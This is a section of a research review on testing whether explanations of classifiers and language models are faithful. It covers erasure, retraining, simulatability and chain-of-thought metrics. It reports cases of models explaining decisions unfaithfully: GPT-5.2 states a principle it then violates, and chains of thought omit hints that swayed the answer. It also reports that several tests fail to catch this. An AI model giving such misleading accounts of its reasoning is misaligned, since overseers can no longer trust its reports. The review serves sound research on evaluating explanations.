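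Their example is a version of BERT that learns the sentiment of single words. To "remove" a word, the evaluator replaces it with a mask token, so every altered input is just that token. The token never appeared in the training data, so the model's output for it is largely arbitrary. If two training runs both give "superb" 0.9 but give the mask token 0.5 and 0.8, the comprehensiveness of "superb" is 0.4 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, even though both runs learned the same thing about the word.

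#### Choosing what to put in the gap

The easiest fix is to remove words in a less disruptive way. Hase and colleagues compared five methods by removing random words and measuring how much accuracy the models lost. The two best methods were replacing the word with the mask token and making the network's attention skip it. Setting the word's vector to zero was up to 10.5 percentage points worse than using the mask token. Deleting the word outright, as DeYoung and colleagues did, was up to 4.7 points worse than skipping it. Averaging over replacements suggested by another language model was very slow and often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

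This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Wang and Wang argue that no replacement has been shown to be truly uninformative. In their image tests, masking random pixels at first lowered the model's score faster than masking the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights regions of an image. By this test, random pixels would be the better explanation. Wang and Wang attribute much of the difference to the pattern of the gaps, because random masking leaves isolated holes all over the image, whereas the pixels Grad-CAM chooses are next to each other.

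### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough fix, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator computes importance scores for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls more than it does when the evaluator replaces random pixels instead, the top-ranked pixels were probably informative.

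A test of ROAR (remove and retrain) used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. One ranking put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, removing those features soon lowered accuracy, which made this worst possible ranking look reasonable. When the model was retrained after each removal, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. On real photographs, several common explanation methods did no better under ROAR than a random ranking.

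Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Retraining also tests a different model from the one the explanation was about. Suppose a classifier relies on "Spielberg" and a faithful method highlights it. Once the name is removed, a new classifier can learn to use "superb" and be just as accurate, so the test doesn't show that the method was faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that if accuracy doesn't fall, either the explanation was poor or the data were redundant.

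Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to account for redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" leaves "liked", which still reveals the sentiment. Their version therefore recomputes the importance scores after each round of masking and retraining. A faithful method should rank "liked" highly once "great" is masked, so the next round masks "liked" too. They masked a further 10% of the words each round because masking one word at a time would have required too much training.

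Madsen and colleagues summarised the results on a scale where 0 means no better than masking random words and 100 means that performance drops at once to its level with every word masked. For an LSTM on pairs of sentences, attention weights scored 36.5 and integrated gradients −13.9. On short film-review sentences the order was reversed, with 15.7 for attention and 37.8 for integrated gradients. They concluded that no method was best for every model and task, so evaluators have to test the combination they intend to use.

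Retraining can also leak the label. If a method finds that "bad" indicates a negative review, the evaluator masks it in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. The new model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. According to Madsen and colleagues, this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

Newer evidence shows that a good ROAR score can also be misleading. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred heat-maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the heat-map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet one type of blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a later variant of the test.

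This is probably because blurred heat-maps remove solid patches. When networks were retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed, they were 71% accurate if the removed pixels were scattered and 28% accurate if they formed one rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on the model. A similar bias might favour text explanations that highlight whole phrases over those that highlight scattered words, but the experiments tested only images.

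### Preparing the model in advance

Another fix is to train the model on texts with missing words before testing its explanations. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each text to the training data, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. How the words were removed then made much less difference.

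It also changed the conclusions about explanation methods. The table gives sufficiency, in percentage points, on sentence pairs for LIME and Anchors. Anchors searches for a few words that almost always keep the prediction the same.

| Method | Ordinary model | Model trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |

Anchors looked better on the ordinary model and worse on the one trained on text with gaps. Scores were often worse on models trained this way. Hase and colleagues thought this was because unfamiliar altered text makes it easier to find words that push an ordinary model's confidence to 0 or 1.

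Even a crude search could find such words. A program that tried random sets of words and kept the one with the best sufficiency score beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Hase and colleagues accepted choosing explanations this way for models trained on text with gaps. But a high score is weak evidence for a highlight chosen for its score, and it would need support from another kind of test.

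In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended this kind of training to any amount of masking. In each batch, half the texts stay whole and the other half have a random share of their words masked, from none to all. RoBERTa trained this way did as well as usual on whole texts from 16 datasets. With every word masked, an ordinarily trained RoBERTa did worse than always guessing the most common label, but the new version didn't.

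They also tested whether the masked texts were still unfamiliar to the network, by comparing its internal representations of them with those of masked texts it had been trained to handle. Earlier fixes had assumed the texts were familiar without checking. Even if a statistical test finds no difference, that doesn't prove the texts are familiar.

The evaluator can test the model that people will use, without retraining it for every explanation method. However, training can take up to about twice as many passes through the data and is sometimes unstable. The approach also requires a model that learned to fill in masked words, and it doesn't help evaluators judge an ordinary classifier that they can't retrain.

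*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and makes this preparation part of the definition of faithfulness. Importance scores must predict the effects of altering the input, and the model must have been prepared for those alterations in training. This condition is sensible for a valid test but awkward as part of a definition, because a highlight on the only word that an ordinary classifier uses would not count as faithful until someone had trained the classifier on texts with gaps.

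### Scores from different models

Edin and colleagues showed that comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which researchers often use to argue that one model is easier to explain than another, can lead to the wrong conclusion even when both explanations are perfect. They took two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1.0, and the weights are the correct importance scores.

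Their version of AOPC removes the inputs one at a time and averages the falls. For the first model, removing the largest contributions first gives falls of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies mostly on one input.

Interactions between words make the difference larger. For the model that needs only one of the adjectives in "great superb film", the best possible ranking scores 0.53 on the same measure and the worst scores 0.27. For the model that needs both, the best scores 0.80 and the worst scores 0.53, the same as the best explanation of the first model.

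Edin and colleagues found similar gaps between trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues also found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had compared unadjusted scores across models.

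Their repair rescales each score by the limits for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both linear models then get 1 for comprehensiveness, as they should. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, and ten words already have 3,628,800 possible orders. Edin and colleagues therefore used a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. For BERT, this took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and ten minutes for one of 512. Keeping five orders at each step was enough for most datasets, but a set of news articles required 1,000.

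Rescaling changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explanation methods for a given model. For sufficiency on longer Yelp reviews, Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Someone choosing between LIME and integrated gradients for one classifier can therefore usually skip rescaling, although Edin and colleagues did not test enough cases to rule out exceptions. Rescaling also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar text, because finding the limits involves running the model on the same kind of fragments.

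*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that assign importance scores, lists erasure as one of several non-equivalent ways to measure faithfulness. Another is to check whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a reference input. Some methods pass that test automatically because of how they compute their scores, so the test can't show whether they are better than other methods.

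Erasure has since spread from classifiers to models that write text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes sentences from a prompt and measures how much of the original output the model still produces, so a good highlight has low comprehensiveness and high sufficiency, the reverse of the original scores. Comprehensiveness was of limited use for every method tested, because a language model can replace the missing information with plausible text learned in training. If the model learned a famous person's birthplace in training, it may write the same biography without the sentence that stated it, just as the simple classifier still had "superb" after losing "great".

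## Testing whether an explanation lets someone predict the model

An accurate account of how a model decides should help someone predict its decisions. Evaluators can test this without asking whether anyone likes the explanation. The test is simplest for a surrogate. Jacovi and Goldberg define a surrogate's fidelity as how often its decisions match the model's. A surrogate that gives the same label as the classifier on 92 of 100 texts has a fidelity of 0.92.

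That number is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the classifier labels 90 of the 100 texts "positive", a surrogate that always predicts "positive" scores 0.90.

Testing a highlight this way requires a person to predict the model's output from it, and how well people can do this is usually called simulatability. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. Later researchers mostly show people a changed input and ask them to predict the model's output, which is easier to score. Doshi-Velez and Kim list both tasks separately from asking people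 which of two explanations is better.

### Guessing the label from highlighted words

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, used forward simulation: crowd workers saw film reviews with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed whether a neural network had classified each review as positive or negative. They were right 52% of the time when the highlighted words were random, and about 85% to 87% of the time when the words were chosen by the better explanation methods.

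The network's mistakes were the most revealing cases, because workers who ignored the highlights and judged the review for themselves would guess the network's label wrong. When the network had classified a positive review as negative, workers who saw ten random words highlighted guessed its label correctly 35.5% of the time. This rose to 78.1% when the ten words were chosen by deleting each word in turn and measuring the effect.

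An accurate highlight can still fail to help people predict the model. The network classified one negative review as positive, partly because it had learned to associate names such as "quentin" and "clint" with praise. The highlight included both names, but also "unhappy", and most workers guessed "negative" because they had no way of knowing about the network's association between the names and praise.

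A false highlight can also lead someone to the right prediction. The classifier that relies only on "Spielberg" labels "A superb cast, directed by Spielberg" as "positive", and someone who sees "superb" highlighted will predict that label. Changing the input exposes the error. Given "A dull cast, directed by Spielberg", a reader who believed the highlight would expect "negative", but the classifier still gives "positive" a probability of 0.88.

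### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test and tried to rule out other ways people could predict the model's outputs correctly. Several earlier studies had asked people to predict the same outputs that were being explained, which is trivial with a method like LIME because it can display the predicted probability.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The models were neural networks that either classified sentences from film reviews or used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

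In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. They never saw explanations for the new inputs. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

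Hase and Bansal also balanced the examples. The model was wrong on half of the inputs in the forward test, so someone who always guessed that the model was correct would score 50%. Half of the edits in the counterfactual test changed the model's prediction.

They compared LIME and Anchors with three other methods. The prototype method shows the stored example most similar to the input, and the decision boundary method lists a series of edits that would reverse the prediction. The composite method combines the other four. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

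| Method | Text | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on census records and the prototype method in the counterfactual test. No method clearly helped on text. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one significant result by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were also wide, around 8 to 13 points either way, so we can't conclude that the other methods are useless.

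An explanation can be true and still not help someone predict the model, as one of the failures shows. The network gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". When three words were changed, including "bittersweet", which became "teary", the label became negative. Anchors had explained the original prediction with the word "bittersweet". That rule covers only texts that contain the word, so it gave participants no guidance about the edited version. Across all five methods, 7 of 13 responses were correct.

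Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted who would get the counterfactual questions right. For text, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. The composite was among the best-rated methods, although it had no clear effect on accuracy.

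### Explanations that give the answer away

Free-text explanations make it harder to keep the model's answer hidden. In one multiple-choice example, a model is asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. It chooses "exhaustion" and explains that if you run too hard, "you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone can predict the model's answer from that explanation without learning how the model reached it, which is called label leakage.

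In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure what an explanation adds beyond leaking the answer. They did not regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimated that about 85% of human explanations leaked the answer on a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% on a set of sentence pairs.

They used a language model, T5, as the simulator that predicts the other model's outputs. It makes each prediction three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the example counts as leaking. The score is then:

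LAS = ½ (gain on leaking examples + gain on non-leaking examples)

Each gain is the simulator's accuracy with both the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose there are 100 examples:

| Does the explanation leak the answer? | Examples | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 64 | 80 | 20 points |
| No | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |

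Without the adjustment, accuracy rises 14 points, from 76% to 90%. The adjusted score is only (20 − 10)/2 = 5 points, because the explanations that didn't leak the answer made predictions worse.

The adjustment made a large difference. The simulator predicted 93.7% of one system's outputs correctly when given that system's explanations of its labels for sentence pairs, but the explanations' adjusted score was −15.8. Human explanations scored 4.3 on the same data. Another system, which wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, scored 6.7, about the same as the human explanations given the margins of error.

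Weighting both groups equally can give a few examples a large effect on the score. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% count for half of the result. The choice of simulator also matters. When three of the researchers acted as simulators on 600 examples, their gains on individual examples correlated only moderately with T5's (0.29).

Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations. Leakage predicted the ratings better than anything else they measured, so the workers seem to have preferred explanations that revealed the answer. The adjusted gain did not correlate well with the ratings.

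### Language models that explain themselves

Recent studies apply counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations of their own answers, usually with other language models as the predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In one dataset, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A predictor then guesses what the model will decide about another real patient who differs in at most two details.

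Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model they explained. Because there is less room to improve when accuracy is already high, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of predicting a model's outputs from 0.80 to 0.86, they remove 0.06/0.20 = 30% of the errors. A rise from 0.70 to 0.76 removes only 0.06/0.30 = 20%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

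The baseline predictor sees the original case, the model's answer to it and the new case, but not the explanation. Subtracting its accuracy removes whatever a predictor could achieve by using its own medical knowledge or by assuming that the model will repeat its answer. Leakage is also less of a problem here, because the explanation is about the original case, and the predictor is already given the model's answer to that case.

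The baseline doesn't control for general information about the task that any competent explanation might contain. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, including a drop from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the process it was supposed to describe. Some of the remaining gain could still come from accurate explanations, since models that give the same answer may use similar criteria.

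Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with questions about passages of text. Giving a predictor a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning improved its predictions of that model's answers to follow-up questions by 24.0 points, and its predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. They concluded that most of the benefit came from information about the task.

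An average gain can also hide explanations that mislead predictors. Among the models Mayne and colleagues checked for this, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. It chose to carry on, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, even though the stated principle still implied carrying on.

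### Is predicting a kind of judging?

Jacovi and Goldberg include forward simulation among the existing faithfulness tests that rest on the model assumption, but their guidelines exclude human judgements of an explanation's quality and any reliance on users' performance. Other researchers disagree about where simulation belongs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness, whereas *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses it under plausibility.

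Predicting a model's output seems different enough from rating an explanation that the ban on judgements of quality doesn't apply. The model's output determines whether a prediction is right, however convincing the reader found the explanation. Hase and Bansal's results support this distinction, since their participants' ratings were a poor guide to who would predict correctly.

The guideline on user performance is harder to dismiss, even though it was aimed at studies in which people try to get the right answer with a model's help, whereas simulation asks them to predict the model's mistakes too. A version of Jacovi and Goldberg's fake heat-maps would still let people predict the model. Suppose a method marks random content words when the model outputs "positive" and random punctuation when it outputs "negative". Readers would soon learn the code and predict every output in a forward test,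 although every heat-map was false. These heat-maps would not help in Hase and Bansal's tests, where participants either get no explanation of the test input or already know the output that the heat-map encodes. Their designs therefore provide better evidence of faithfulness than a forward test in which people see an explanation of the output they have to predict.

Even a well-designed test can give credit for correct predictions made for the wrong reasons. Someone who wrongly believed that COMPAS used race, for example, could still predict many of its scores. Changed inputs reveal the error only if race varies separately from age and criminal history, and such cases may be rare among real records like those Mayne and colleagues used. Their term "perfectly faithful" is therefore too strong for an explanation with a normalised gain of 1. Simulation may also fail to detect when the first part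 of a select-predict model has in effect already chosen the label and picks words that signal it.

The result also depends on what the predictor already knows. Mayne and colleagues give an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), in which a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will then say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, one has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy as a predictor by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model gained less largely because it was already more accurate without explanations.

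A predictor may also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of the task and the names of the labels. The classifier they had to predict was wrong on half of the test examples, so always answering with the correct label would have scored 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions. Adding explanations usually changed the scores little.

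Replacing the label names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" prevented this shortcut but reintroduced leakage. The best-scoring explanation tested just gave the real name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon". Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberately uninformative explanation of this kind as a baseline in any such comparison. A method that doesn't score higher than this baseline may only be helping the predictor work out what the labels mean.

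## What a passed or failed faithfulness test shows

An explanation method can fail one of these tests and still be faithful, or pass and be unfaithful. Most of the tests rely on an assumption about how models behave to connect faithfulness to something an evaluator can observe. The reasoning in each case is that a faithful method will pass if the assumption is true.

When a method fails, at least one of the two must be false, but the result doesn't show which. A pass doesn't establish either one. With the classifier that treated "great film" and "superb film" differently, for example, the faithful method failed the test and the method that always highlights the adjective passed.

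A failed test therefore counts against an explanation only to the extent that the test's assumption is believable. Lyu and colleagues don't recommend robustness as a measure of faithfulness, because an unstable explanation may come from an unstable model. They prefer a check that replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers to see whether the explanations change. If the explanations stay the same, it is hard to attribute the failure to the assumption, since a network with random weights has learned nothing about the task.

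A pass is stronger evidence of faithfulness when fewer unfaithful methods would also pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks a method has a 50% chance of being faithful, and that 90% of faithful methods would pass a test. If 60% of unfaithful methods would also pass, a pass raises the chance that the method is faithful only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. If only 10% would, a pass raises it to 90%.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) examines an easy test of this kind, in which a language model writes an intermediate result and a fixed rule determines which decision that result implies. The evaluator then checks whether the model made that decision. A match shows that the decision is consistent with the intermediate result, but the model might have used a shortcut that happened to lead to the same decision. The paper therefore adds a harder condition, that the decision must change accordingly when someone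 changes the intermediate result.

Lyu and colleagues say that passing more tests should give us more confidence, which is true if the tests don't share a weakness. Erasure tests often share one because, as Lyu and colleagues also point out, these tests in effect use one explanation method (remove a word and see what happens) as the correct answer. A method that computes its scores by removing words therefore has an advantage on all of them.

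### Why no number of passes is enough

Jacovi and Goldberg considered the prediction assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One suitable counterexample is enough to disprove faithfulness, whereas proving it might require checking every possible input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word texts.

Even a complete check would show only that the method always passes the test. A method that ranks words by their position would also always pass a stability test. Jacovi and Goldberg also suggest that, in theory, we could call explanations faithful if all models that make the same decisions received the same explanations. Ranking words by position meets that condition too, even though it ignores the model's reasoning, so the condition can't be sufficient.

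An evaluator can estimate how often a method fails. If it fails on a share p of texts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random texts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. An evaluator who finds no failures in 300 random texts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts with no failures. If 3 of the 300 texts produce failures, the limit is about 2.6%.

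This bound applies only to the test that the evaluator ran and the kind of text they sampled. Suppose 0.5% of film reviews mention Spielberg, and the method is wrong about all of them. A random sample of 300 reviews has a 22% chance of including none of them. The bound would still be correct, since 0.5% is below 1%, but a developer could not use it to determine whether the classifier relied on directors' names. To find that out, the developer should draw 300 reviews that mention directors.

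Tests that search for failures can show that failures exist, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Yin and colleagues' program, for example, looked for the synonyms that changed an explanation the most.

The calculation also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Comprehensiveness, for example, is a number, so someone has to decide beforehand how small a fall in confidence counts as a failure. Choosing the limit after seeing the results would make the 95% meaningless.

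### Does every explanation have to fail somewhere?

By 2020, researchers had shown that many explanation methods were unfaithful on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue whatever methods people tried. They argued that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means, by the pigeonhole principle, that the explanation and the reasoning must differ on some inputs.

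A text of ten words has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible highlights, and a network can process it in far more than 1,024 ways. By the pigeonhole principle, at least two of those ways must receive the same highlight.

But a shared highlight can be accurate for two different models. Suppose one classifier gives "superb" a weight of 2, another gives it a weight of 3, and both give every other word 0. A highlight on "superb" correctly shows which word each classifier used but leaves out the weight. Some explanations omit such details and are still true of every input. For example, a rule could state that either classifier gives "positive" a probability above 0.5 exactly when the text contains "superb".

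Loss of information shows that an explanation is incomplete, but it shows that the explanation is unfaithful only if a faithful explanation has to be complete. Lyu and colleagues list completeness as a separate principle, although they note that some researchers treat it as a condition of faithfulness. They also list minimality, the principle that an explanation should include only the smallest number of necessary factors.

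The argument is stronger against explanations that imply more. LIME's linear model predicts a probability for every altered copy of a text. If the classifier isn't linear over those copies, some of the predictions must be wrong, not just incomplete. An incomplete explanation is also false if someone presents it as complete, for example by giving "great" as the only reason for a decision when "superb" was another.

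Researchers disagree about whether omissions make a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, unfaithful. In one common test, researchers add a hint about the answer to the prompt and count the chain of thought as unfaithful if the hint affects the answer but is not mentioned in the chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because any written account has to compress a computation spread across the network. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed this test counted as faithful on other tests.

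When a hint influenced a model's answer, an explanation of that answer should mention the hint, even though omitting it isn't the same as making a false statement. Good results on other tests are reassuring only if those tests work.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and formally defining when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". Researchers could measure faithfulness separately for each model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. They could also measure it for groups of similar inputs, or even single inputs, so that people could rely on some explanations from a method that is unreliable overall. Jacovi and Goldberg left the definitions to future work. A failure rate on a test is a step towards such a measure, but it shows how faithful a method is only if the test is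 sound.

### Checking the tests against known answers

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) begin *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* by observing that faithfulness tests can contradict each other. For one sentence praising a "cop story", LIME ranked last of four explanation methods by sufficiency but first by how few words had to be removed before the label changed.

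"A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods" proposed judging a test by its diagnosticity. Given two explanations of the same decision, one more faithful than the other, diagnosticity is the probability that the test gives the more faithful one the better score. Because it wasn't known which explanations were faithful, the study compared the output of methods such as LIME and integrated gradients with random importance scores, and assumed that the random scores were less faithful.

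Comprehensiveness favoured the non-random explanation about 76% of the time, and sufficiency about 74%. The figure was about 9% for a test based only on whether removing the top word changes the label, largely because the label usually stayed the same for both explanations.

Chan and colleagues called it a paradox that they needed to know which explanations were more faithful to check the tests for faithfulness. They assumed which explanation in each pair was more faithful, and proved that if this is wrong for a small share of pairs, the estimate is off by no more than that share. If 10% of pairs were the wrong way round, a measured 76% could mean anything from 66% to 86%, but nobody knows the true share. Two of the six method variants they used also work by removing or masking words, which probably helped the erasure tests.

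#### Planted reasoning

Bastings and colleagues avoided the paradox by planting tokens that determined the label. Besides the single token and the ordered pair, they used a shortcut in which "#0" or "#1" determined the label only if a third token was also present. For shortcuts with more than one token, they also put some of the tokens into ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so that the networks wouldn't treat every text containing one as unusual.

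The table gives the share of planted tokens that each of two methods ranked at the top for IMDB reviews. Both methods start from a word's gradient, which is a vector of numbers. "Gradient size" is the magnitude of that vector. "Gradient × input" multiplies each number in it by the matching number in the word's representation and adds the products.

| Method | Network | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
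|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient size | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient size | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

A pass applies only to the version of the method, the kind of network and the kind of reasoning that were tested. An evaluator who tested only single tokens on the LSTM would have given both methods a perfect score. But on the same network and reviews, neither method found more than half of the planted tokens when the label depended on a token in context. On BERT, a small change to the method, averaging the gradient's values instead of taking its magnitude, lowered the single-token score from 0.99 to about 0.4.

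#### Edited reasoning

Planted tokens can be used to check whether explanation methods work. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied a similar idea to faithfulness tests. They edited a language model in two ways so that both versions would give the same answer for different reasons.

Suppose one version of a model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer "No" to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first version but not to the second, so a good test should score that explanation higher for the first version.

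In another task, the model has to count how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The correct answer is two. If an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, the answer is still two, but the model should now count the countertop and the kiwifruit.

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by adding the false facts to the prompt and used explanations written to match each edit. They examined seven tests on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Several of the tests alter a chain of thought and measure the effect on the answer's probability. If the model relied on the chain, cutting it short, replacing it with dots or inserting a mistake should lower the probability, while rewording it should make no difference. Another test compares each input word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation.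 The scores measure diagnosticity, and guessing would give 0.50.

| Test of the chain of thought | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Reword it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| Compare word contributions | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

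No test beat guessing for both models on every task. Rewording was the most reliable, with scores significantly above 0.50 in five of eight cases. No test was significantly better than guessing on multi-step reasoning questions. The dots test is the most worrying, because it was the best test for Qwen on facts but usually favoured the wrong explanation for Gemma. The tests did not consistently improve on larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters.

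Two tests of explanations written after the answer did far worse. Simulatability scored between 0.005 and 0.077. The other test inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. It scored 0.000 throughout.

These figures are so low partly because the scoring formula counts a tie as a miss. Suppose a test gives both explanations the same score in 96% of pairs and ranks half of the remaining pairs correctly. Its diagnosticity is 0.02, but breaking each tie with a coin toss would raise it to 0.50. The near-zero scores show that these tests rarely distinguished the explanations, not that they favoured the unfaithful ones.

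Zaman and Srivastava also found that tests with continuous scores did much better than versions that only record whether the answer changed. For Qwen on facts, the test that replaces the chain of thought with dots reached 0.824 with continuous scores and 0.008 with the yes-or-no version. Some of that gain comes from having fewer ties, but breaking ties at random would not have raised the yes-or-no version to 0.824.

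Evaluating tests with edited models also assumes that the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for facts, but less than half the time for a task about analogies between capital cities. When a test does badly on that task, either the test is poor or the edit may have failed, so the results for facts are better evidence.

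#### Newer checks

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built tasks in which the model's output reveals some of the steps it must have computed. This let them label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models as faithful or unfaithful. Most of the faithfulness tests they tried were close to chance at telling the two apart. Given a random faithful chain of thought and a random unfaithful one, the best test scored the faithful one higher about 70% of the time. For single steps of reasoning, the best figure was 59%, from a different test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that labels like these depend on the particular tasks, so the tests might do better or worse on other tasks.

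A test can also reliably distinguish two models but rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checked its own measures on two models, one of which should have been more faithful. The two models differed significantly on every measure, but one measure gave the better score to the model that should have been less faithful.

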